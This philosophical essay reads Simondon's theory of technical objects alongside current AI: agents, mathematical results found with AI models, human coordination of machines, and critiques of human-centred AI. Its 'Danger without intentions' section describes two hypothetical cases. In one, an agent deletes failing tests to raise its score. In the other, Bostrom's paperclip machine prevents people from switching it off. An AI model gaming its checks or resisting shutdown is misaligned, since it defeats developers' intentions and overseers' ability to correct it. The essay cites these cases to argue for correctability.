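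Ludovico Rella asks whether an algorithm that developers let browse the web or control a laptop is an individual where the plain model was not, and if so, what threshold it has crossed. Rella's abstract leaves these questions open, but Simondon's definition of a technical individual as a machine with its own associated milieu suggests an answer. A plain chatbot produces a reply and stops, whereas an agent that writes notes to a file and consults them an hour later depends on surroundings that its own work has partly made. That would be a technical threshold, and crossing it would not make the agent a person. Saitta (2024), in *Simondon today*, goes further and argues that the "digital subject" is a technical individual distinct from the human subject, and that it short-circuits the human subject's individuation. This comes close to restoring the idea of the machine as a double of the human,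 which Simondon wanted to remove.

*Conversing with a Conversational Agent* argues that chatbots really do converse, contrary to the common view that they only simulate conversation. The paper likens conversation to multiplication, which a computer really performs, rather than to a storm, which it can only simulate. When a researcher proposes a hypothesis, the model raises an objection, the researcher disputes it and the model revises it, each contribution changes the next. A book can't respond to its reader in this way. The paper distinguishes this reciprocity from moral reciprocity, because nobody takes on an obligation when a model makes a promise or apologizes.

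The paper separates a chatbot's effects on people from the question of whether it has an inner life. In one of its examples, an adolescent who confides in a chatbot may come away with a distorted self-image, although the chatbot felt nothing. Someone who thinks conversation requires two minds will object that the paper is right only by definition, but that dispute matters less than this distinction.

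### Malaspina on invention and optimization

In *Invention and Metamorphosis*, Malaspina (2024) would also stop using the word "intelligence" for these systems. The argument begins with Simondon's 1965–66 lectures on imagination, where he held that mental images develop in a cycle. They start as anticipations, before any contact with an object. Experience then adapts them, and finally they join into a tight system in which each image constrains the others. Invention happens when the system loosens and the images reorganize around a new principle, which starts the cycle again at a higher level.

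Simondon compared this with metamorphosis, in which a larva loses its specialized organization before the butterfly takes shape. In an earlier lecture he had drawn on the psychologist Arnold Gesell's observations of infants. A baby with a settled pattern of night waking begins to wake at any moment, and is less well adapted for a while, before settling into a new pattern with fewer meals. Malaspina considers this temporary dissolution essential to invention and finds nothing like it in machine learning. A language model's text may resemble a person's, but the comparison with metamorphosis concerns the process of change rather than its products.

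Malaspina draws on Yagmur Denizhan, an engineer and philosopher at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul, for the contrast with machines. Denizhan distinguishes the modelled, which is whatever a system's picture of reality covers, from the unmodelled, which the system leaves out without detecting the omission. Intelligence, for Denizhan, is activity at the border between the two. In Denizhan's terms, mode A is routine thinking with an existing model, while mode B changes the model to include something it left out. Machines, on this account, adjust parameters within a model that people have set for them. Denizhan therefore proposes calling this "automated optimization", and Malaspina adopts the term.

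The one-weight network y = wx can illustrate the point. Suppose its designers train it on two pairs, "1 gives 1" and "2 gives 4". The total squared error is smallest at w = 1.8, where the network outputs 1.8 and 3.6. The formula y = x² would fit both pairs exactly, but no value of w turns y = wx into a square, so squares belong to the unmodelled for this network.

Malaspina looks for exceptions and thinks evolutionary computation comes closest. This kind of program creates many candidate solutions, scores them, and makes the next generation by combining candidates and altering them at random. It can produce very varied solutions, but programmers supply the scoring criteria. Malaspina asks whether such a program could revise its own criteria, or move from solving problems to inventing them. The computer scientist Christina Lu, whom Malaspina cites, speculates that deliberate mutations and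 mistakes might eventually let models evolve in a more open way.

Malaspina's claim that data are not information supports the same conclusion. On this reading, information must also bring about a new system that connects what was separate, as when the slight mismatch between the images in our two eyes leads us to see depth. Data are given beforehand and do not do this by themselves, which conflicts with Coté and Aires's reading of data as preindividual potential. Malaspina's reading is closer to Simondon, because although the gap between a network's output and its target might look like a tension, the designers supply it from outside.

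The difficulty is that "fixed" is ambiguous. The formula y = wx can express only straight lines through the origin. A large language model also has a fixed layout, and its weights usually stay fixed after training, but it can suggest a formula with a square in it and check whether that works. So a system may have a fixed formula and still be flexible in the ideas it can express. Similarly, people arrive at new ideas without growing a new brain anatomy.

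### Two mathematical results of 2026

Malaspina's article appeared before AI systems settled two famous mathematical problems, so the comparison that follows is not Malaspina's. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A rescaled grid gives n to the power 1 + C/log log n, where C is a constant, so the exponent shrinks towards 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

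In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many n, the model's arrangements have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Mathematicians can describe Erdős's grid using the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with number systems that have richer symmetries and used deep results from algebraic number theory to prove that suitable systems exist.

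This was hardly routine work, since OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics, and according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, nobody had successfully applied these ideas to the problem before. Within weeks mathematicians improved on the result, and four of them used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture. If answering a question that comes with its own test of success doesn't count as invention, as a defender of Malaspina could argue, then a human's solution to the same problem wouldn't count either, nor would a large part of human mathematics.

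The other result concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. One such map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches or shrinks small regions, is 1 everywhere, and the polynomial map that sends (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes it. According to the Jacobian conjecture, a polynomial inverse exists whenever this determinant is a constant other than zero.

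In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with the company's model Claude Fable. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed it with Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao notes that the example is extremely quick to verify and that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

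In both cases the main question came from people. Erdős posed the first, and OpenAI's staff chose to test their model on a collection of his problems. Ramos and colleagues report that Alpöge, in the announcement, credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the second. How people present a problem can also matter. According to Quanta Magazine, two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, found that GPT-5.2 made little headway on an Erdős problem if they told it that nobody knew the answer. People also found new questions in what the machines produced. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen use simple properties to explain which products of variables appear in the counterexample, but leave its coefficients as an open problem.

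OpenAI writes that people "choose the problems that matter". This describes a division of labour but does not show that a model could not choose. The line between solving and posing problems is not sharp, since the model had to pose a new problem, whether number systems with the right properties exist, in order to solve the original one. The two results are good evidence against the view that a system trained by optimization can do only mode A work. They do not test whether such a system could find, unprompted, a question that would occupy mathematicians for eighty years.

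"Automated optimization" accurately describes training, in which a program reduces an error step by step, but it poorly describes what the trained model did with Erdős's problem. In the same way, seeing is not a form of reproduction, even though natural selection produced eyes by favouring animals that left more offspring.

### Danger without intentions

Some writers extend the argument about robots to warnings about AI. In *Notes on Gilbert Simondon’s “On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects”*, a post on a machine-learning blog, Perone's (2025) examples of a culture defending itself against technology include the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that full AI could end the human race. Liljenberg counts people who want to align superintelligence with human interests among those who subordinate machines. If the robot is a myth, their worry about superintelligence may look like superstition.

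The case for taking the risk seriously does not depend on a robot, however. Suppose a developer tells an agent to make a program pass its tests, and scores it by the share of tests that pass. The agent can repair the program or delete the failing tests. If deleting them is easier and the score doesn't penalize it, a system that selects actions by their effect on the score will delete them. It will then have acted against the developer's wishes without resentment or any other feeling. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's example applies the same reasoning to a far more powerful machine, which turns everything within reach into paperclips because its goal is to make as many as possible. Such a machine would also tend to prevent people from switching it off, because plans in which it stays on produce more paperclips.

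None of Simondon's five premises answers this. He denied that machines have hostile intentions, but the risk argument requires only a capable system with a goal that differs from what people want. The likelihood of a serious failure depends on how particular systems behave, which his argument about the robot does not address.

Simondon's vocabulary describes the danger rather well. The paperclip machine's goal is closed, because the machine ignores any reason to stop, but its means are open, because it uses any information that helps it make paperclips. Simondon expected a purely automatic machine to give poor results, but a machine with a closed goal and open means could give very powerful ones. A follower of Simondon should therefore want people to be able to correct the goal while the machine is running, as many AI safety researchers do. Liljenberg's comparison with slavery doesn't fit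 this aim. Correcting an agent is no more enslavement than fitting brakes to a lorry, unless the agent has interests of its own, which is what the robot myth assumes.

Correcting an open agent is also harder than it sounds. An agent that anyone can redirect may be as dangerous as one that nobody can, so it has to accept some signals and refuse others. The people responsible for it also have to notice when something is wrong, but engineers openly admit that they do not always understand the AI systems they have built, as Reigeluth observes in the abstracts that Iapaolo and colleagues collected.

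## The human as coordinator of machines

People can correct an AI system only if somebody is in a position to notice that it has gone wrong. Simondon described such a position in the introduction to his 1958 book on machines, where he wrote that open machines need a human being as their "permanent organizer", much as the musicians in an orchestra need a conductor. The conductor follows the piece as intensely as the players do. The conductor slows them down or hurries them on, they do the same in return, and each player keeps in touch with the rest through the conductor.

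Simondon knew that machines can exchange signals without human help. For example, one electronic oscillator can keep time by pulses from another. But someone has to set how far it responds to those pulses, and Simondon considered this adjustment of the margin of indeterminacy the coordinator's work.

Suppose a chain of shops uses one program to forecast sales and another to order stock. The first forecasts that a shop will sell 70 loaves a week, but the second treats the figure as 70 a day. The owner sees costs rise, a supervisor sees both programs running without error messages, and a customer sees full shelves. Many companies would add a "human in the loop", who must approve a system's decisions before they take effect, but that person approves the order because 70 loaves looks normal. A coordinator in Simondon's sense knows what the number means in each program and repairs the connection.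 One person can hold several of these positions, but owning a system or approving its decisions doesn't provide the knowledge needed to coordinate it. Simondon thought that owners and engineers could be as alienated from machines as factory workers if they cared only about the money machines made.

In the conductor passage, Simondon claims that machines cannot coordinate themselves and advises people to understand them from within instead of commanding them from above. His reason for the claim appears in a passage that de Freitas quotes in *Technics and Text*: a living being can change the form of a problem, whereas for a machine "there are no problems, only data". To the ordering program, 70 is an input like any other. Either the claim or the advice could hold without the other. People might still need to understand machines that coordinated themselves, in order to answer for the results,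 and if machines do need people to coordinate them, those people may do it badly, knowing only which button to press.

### From mastery to maintenance

*How to Teach Machines in Artificial Intelligence?* (Del Fabbro 2021) uses case studies to show that machine learning models need constant care from engineers and programmers. Del Fabbro reads Simondon alongside John Dewey, the American philosopher who wanted children to learn by doing rather than by drill. Developers mostly drill their models, and Del Fabbro fears that a society which trains machines this way will not feel responsible for what they do. I doubt that drill leads to irresponsibility, since people who train guard dogs by drill are still held responsible when the dogs bite. The finding about care is more useful here because it supports Simondon's description for the machines of 2021, although it cannot show that only people could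 provide the care.

At the Milan panel, Tyler Reigeluth asked who could play the conductor for a system as large as those now in use. Simondon wanted schools and other institutions to spread technical culture, but he ultimately grounded it in what an individual knows and can do. AI systems are too complex for one person's knowledge and skill, and many specialists divide the work of building and running them. Reigeluth would therefore look for technical culture in groups that share knowledge and skill and take care of a system together. This culture would include playing with a system and looking after it, as well as expertise. Iapaolo and colleagues describe this as a move from mastery to maintenance.

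That is closer to how organizations run large systems, but dividing the knowledge can leave gaps. The forecasting team and the ordering team might each take excellent care of their own program while the bread goes stale. Somebody still has to look after the connections between the programs, and specialization makes this part of the conductor's work harder.

### Learning how AI operates

Many people want schools to use AI for personalized lessons, or to teach pupils to use it safely and competently, but Susana Aires observes that few have worked out how to teach pupils how it works. In an abstract printed by Iapaolo and colleagues, Aires proposes lessons that combine pictures with discussion and intuition with concepts, and that use analogies where a model is too opaque to examine directly. Daechsel (2021), in *Simondon’s Technical Culture and a Politics of Problems*, explains that Simondon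 himself wanted such teaching because people need it to take a meaningful part in society.

A class could train a single-weight network by hand and watch the error shrink. The pupils would then understand training much better than most users do. This would be a good start for a coordinator of machines but far from sufficient, because the pupils still couldn't explain why a large model gave a particular answer.

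Explainable AI, a family of techniques for presenting the reasons behind a system's output, might contribute to a technical culture. In *Openness and Closure*, Morato, Viana and Reigeluth (2025) ask when it would do so. Starting from Simondon's notion of information, they conclude that an explanation succeeds only if it changes how the receiver understands and can deal with the system. In one of their examples, a bank's program assesses a credit application. The program could list the factors behind its decision, such as income and credit history, show where the data came from and how it weighed them, and let the applicant test how a higher income would affect the decision.

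Morato and colleagues add that a technical culture in Simondon's sense requires people to be able to modify or repurpose a system as well as understand it. Most explanation techniques don't offer this, and most platforms discourage users from "gaming the system". Developers aren't always better placed, since many of them work on small, disconnected pieces of a product. In another example, ChatGPT shows the Python code it used to count the days between two dates. Morato and colleagues think this helps dispel the illusion that the program thinks like a person, but doubt that ordinary users would regard it as an explanation. It is also incomplete, because the code explains the count but not how the model came to write the code.

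### What "human-centred" leaves out

Luuk Stellinga, another speaker in Milan, criticizes the popular phrase "human-centred AI". Stellinga argues that people who use it tend to treat AI as a means to human ends, and so reduce the problem to keeping humans in control and overlook the values already built into a system. For example, a hiring program that ranks applicants by years of unbroken employment penalizes people who left work to raise children, however firmly the managers control it. Stellinga also argues that Simondon paid too little attention to technical objects as public things that connect people as citizens, and that he may lack the means to deal with the environmental harm caused by technical progress.

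Stellinga's criticism shows that control is insufficient, but control still matters. A conductor listens to the orchestra but also has to be able to stop it. Iapaolo and colleagues report that the panel's papers on ethics challenged the idea of governing AI through sovereign oversight. This challenge is right if it means that no overseer stands outside the system and sees all of it, but that would be a poor reason to give up the ability to switch the system off.

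*What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025) defines AI as any relationship in which people hand over some of their cognitive labour to machines. It argues that AI is human-centred because it cannot work without people, whom the system often hides. Workers who label training images, for example, are as close to the machine's operation as anybody, but they usually have no say in how its parts fit together, so being involved in the process does not make them its coordinators.

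Matt Ratto and Sarah Gram question whether the human and the machine are separate to begin with. They apply Simondon's idea of individuation to both at once and borrow the term "intra-action" from the physicist and philosopher Karen Barad, who uses it for relations that form the things they relate. On this view, generative AI changes how people and machines share agency, so picturing it as an adversary confronting humanity from outside is misleading. But the sharing is uneven. Someone who drafts letters with a language model every day may gradually start to write differently, while the model's weights stay the same until its developers retrain it.

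### Can people coordinate systems that shape them?

Rantala and Muilu (2023), in *Simondon, Control and the Digital Domain*, describe this influence as modulation, a term that both Simondon and Deleuze used. Modulation is a fluid form of control that adjusts the conditions in which people act, so nobody needs to give them orders. It works on what Deleuze called "dividuals", partial profiles made for a particular purpose, so it doesn't require knowledge of the whole person. In an example they take from the philosopher Maurizio Lazzarato, a cash machine needs only a code and an amount, and it excludes customers who don't supply them correctly. Social media platforms build such profiles from people's past actions and use them to recommend what to look at next. Rantala and Muilu think that control through blockchains, the shared digital ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, can even be total.

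This is a serious problem for Simondon's image of the conductor. A manager who learns about a company's systems from a dashboard will worry about whatever the dashboard displays. But Simondon accepted that coordinators are open to influence. His conductor responds to the players, and Rantala and Muilu quote his remark that technical networks acquire "normative power". They also retain his view of people as the organizers and interpreters of machines. To coordinate a system, a person must be able to change its conditions as well as respond to them. The customer at the cash machine can't do this, but some of the bank's engineers can. Modulation therefore refutes the idea that everyone who uses a digital system helps to coordinate it, though some people may still do so.

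Bernard Stiegler worried about what he called "proletarianization", the loss of knowledge that occurs when a skill passes into a machine and the people who had it no longer need it, as when weavers became loom operators. Anne Alombert applies this idea to generative AI in an abstract for the University of Lisbon's *Individuating Simondon* (2024), warning that digital technology may spread proletarianization to everybody. Alombert follows Stiegler in treating technical objects as "pharmacological", able, like a drug, to poison or cure. As a cure, Alombert proposes combining Simondon's open objects and technical culture with Stiegler's "contributory" technologies, which people help to shape. "Pharmacology of computational automata", Alombert's article in Aion's *Where are the Technologies of the Future?* (2026), returns to the subject, and its subtitle describes a move from generative AI to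 "contributive recommendation".

The loss of technical knowledge is a bigger problem for Simondon's advice that humans should coordinate machines than for his description of that role. Conductors generally learn an instrument before they lead an orchestra. If junior programmers stop writing code because agents write it for them, fewer people may later be able to judge what the agents produce, even if everyone agrees that someone should.

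Ekin Erkan, who debated these questions with Stiegler, thinks Stiegler was too pessimistic. *A Promethean Philosophy of External Technologies, Empiricism, & the Concept* (Erkan, 2020) draws on two of Hegel's terms, both of which translators often render as "alienation". *Entäusserung* is putting one's thought into an external object and understanding oneself better through it. *Entfremdung* is estrangement, in which something a person needs for self-understanding becomes separate from them. All estrangement involves externalization, but the reverse doesn't hold. In Plato's *Meno*, which Erkan discusses, an uneducated boy uses lines drawn in the sand to work out how to double the area of a square. The drawing holds part of the reasoning, and the boy knows more as a result. Erkan objects that Stiegler treats every such transfer as a loss, which leaves no way to measure how much freedom people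 have gained or could still gain.

The dispute also concerns deep learning. Erkan argues that describing media as extensions of the mind does little to demystify systems such as AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go, and that Simondon's attention to internal operations is a better starting point. The distinction between the two kinds of alienation seems right to me, but it doesn't settle which kind a given tool will produce. For example, a student who asks a model to check a proof may learn from it, while one who asks for the finished proof may not.

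### Who appoints the conductor?

Voss (2019), in *Invention and capture*, objects that Simondon described the evolution of machines almost as a natural process, analysing the internal logic of invention in great detail but leaving out its political and economic setting. Voss draws on Marx to argue that economic pressure and political interests directly prompt inventions, especially where institutions organize research. The argument applies to AI, where a few companies own most of the computing power needed to train the largest models, and an outsider who understood such a model perfectly would still have no authority to change it.

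De Freitas considers the criticism unfair if it means giving up the study of algorithms. *Technics and Text* recommends working at several scales, from the artificial neuron to the platforms, policies and publicity around it, and credits Simondon with doing something similar. Simondon's essay *Culture and technics* gives this some support. According to *Introduction to Simondon*, the essay extends his project to the development of capitalist society and its possible transformation, and replaces the opposition between technology and culture with a tension between pre-industrial and industrial forms of technical culture.

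These replies show that Simondon's method is compatible with economic analysis, but they leave open who gets to coordinate. The credit applicant, for example, may learn how the bank weighed an income, but this knowledge does not oblige the bank to weigh it differently. Morato and colleagues suggest that applicants might use what they learn to negotiate, join pressure groups or go to court, but in each case their power would come from something other than technical understanding.

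Silvestre Gristina offers a more technical answer in the Lisbon abstracts. The Italian Marxist Raniero Panzieri had argued that capitalist purposes are built into machines, so new owners would inherit those purposes. Gristina uses Simondon to look for accessory parts of such a machine that could serve a different function in a socialist setting and change how the whole machine develops. The idea is promising because it makes economic criticism depend on knowing the machine in detail, but his abstract gives no example of a part converted in this way.

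### Which human?

Simondon wrote about "man" and machines as though anyone could take the conductor's place. Ramon Amaro's *The Black Technical Object* (2022) combines Simondon's philosophy with that of Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist who analysed how colonial racism makes Black people doubt themselves and the world around them. Amaro argues that some machine learning systems measure everyone against a white prototype. Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist whose work he discusses, understood face-detection software well, but it failed to register her until she put on a white mask.

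Amaro rejects adding more Black faces to the training data as a solution, according to the Barcelona museum MACBA's notes to a podcast interview. One reason is that recognition depends on reducing difference. Amaro explains in *As if* that a vision program has to remove inconsistencies to produce a coherent picture, which is a problem when the standard of coherence it uses already reflects a racial order. Better data would help someone whom a door camera fails to recognize, but that person would still be included as an object to classify, with no part in deciding what the camera is for.

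Simondon's philosophy can partly answer the objection, since he thought individuals are never finished and always keep some unresolved potential. Amaro uses this idea to describe Black being as a phase that comes before the racialized body and could take other forms. Keating (2025), in a review also titled *The Black Technical Object*, admires the project but finds it unclear how Fanon's social explanation of racialized individuals and Simondon's general account of how things come into being make a single theory. The conductor passage remains open to Amaro's criticism, because a theory of coordination has to explain how some people came to be coordinators while others appear only in the data.

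### Two tests from late 2026

These objections mostly concern Simondon's advice. His descriptive claim that machines cannot coordinate themselves is easier to test against what AI systems do. The two comparisons that follow do not appear in any of the works above.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, found with Anthropic's model Claude. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The earlier part of the work fits Simondon's description well, because a person was steering an open machine. The last part counts against the word "permanent", because a person whom the machine has left behind is no longer coordinating it. This is one participant's account of one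 project, and it leaves open whether Claude could have reached the last part without Alpöge.

The proof also bears on the advice, because nobody has to understand it from within to trust the result. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Understanding it is still valuable for its own sake, since mathematicians also want to know why the theorem is true. A later version of 76,000 lines, which Michael Rubinstein (2026) confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, is a better place to start for that.

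The other test comes closer to the conductor's job. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave the model Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model drew conclusions from the results. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each problem among 24 human experts.

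Here one machine directed another and interpreted the results, which, in Simondon's description, only people do. Jaffe and Sherburn did choose the problems and decide how to measure success, and a defender could argue that this made them the coordinators. But choosing the programme for a concert is different from conducting it. Simondon wanted a person among the machines while they worked, so his claim becomes much weaker if setting the task is enough to make someone the coordinator.

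*TasteVal* doesn't test the advice, because it measures how well the model chose experiments, not how well anyone understood the model. A laboratory that acts on such a model's conclusions is still responsible for them, so it has a reason to learn how the model reaches them. But for this kind of work, it can no longer rely on Simondon's reason, which was that the machines could not work together without a person between them.
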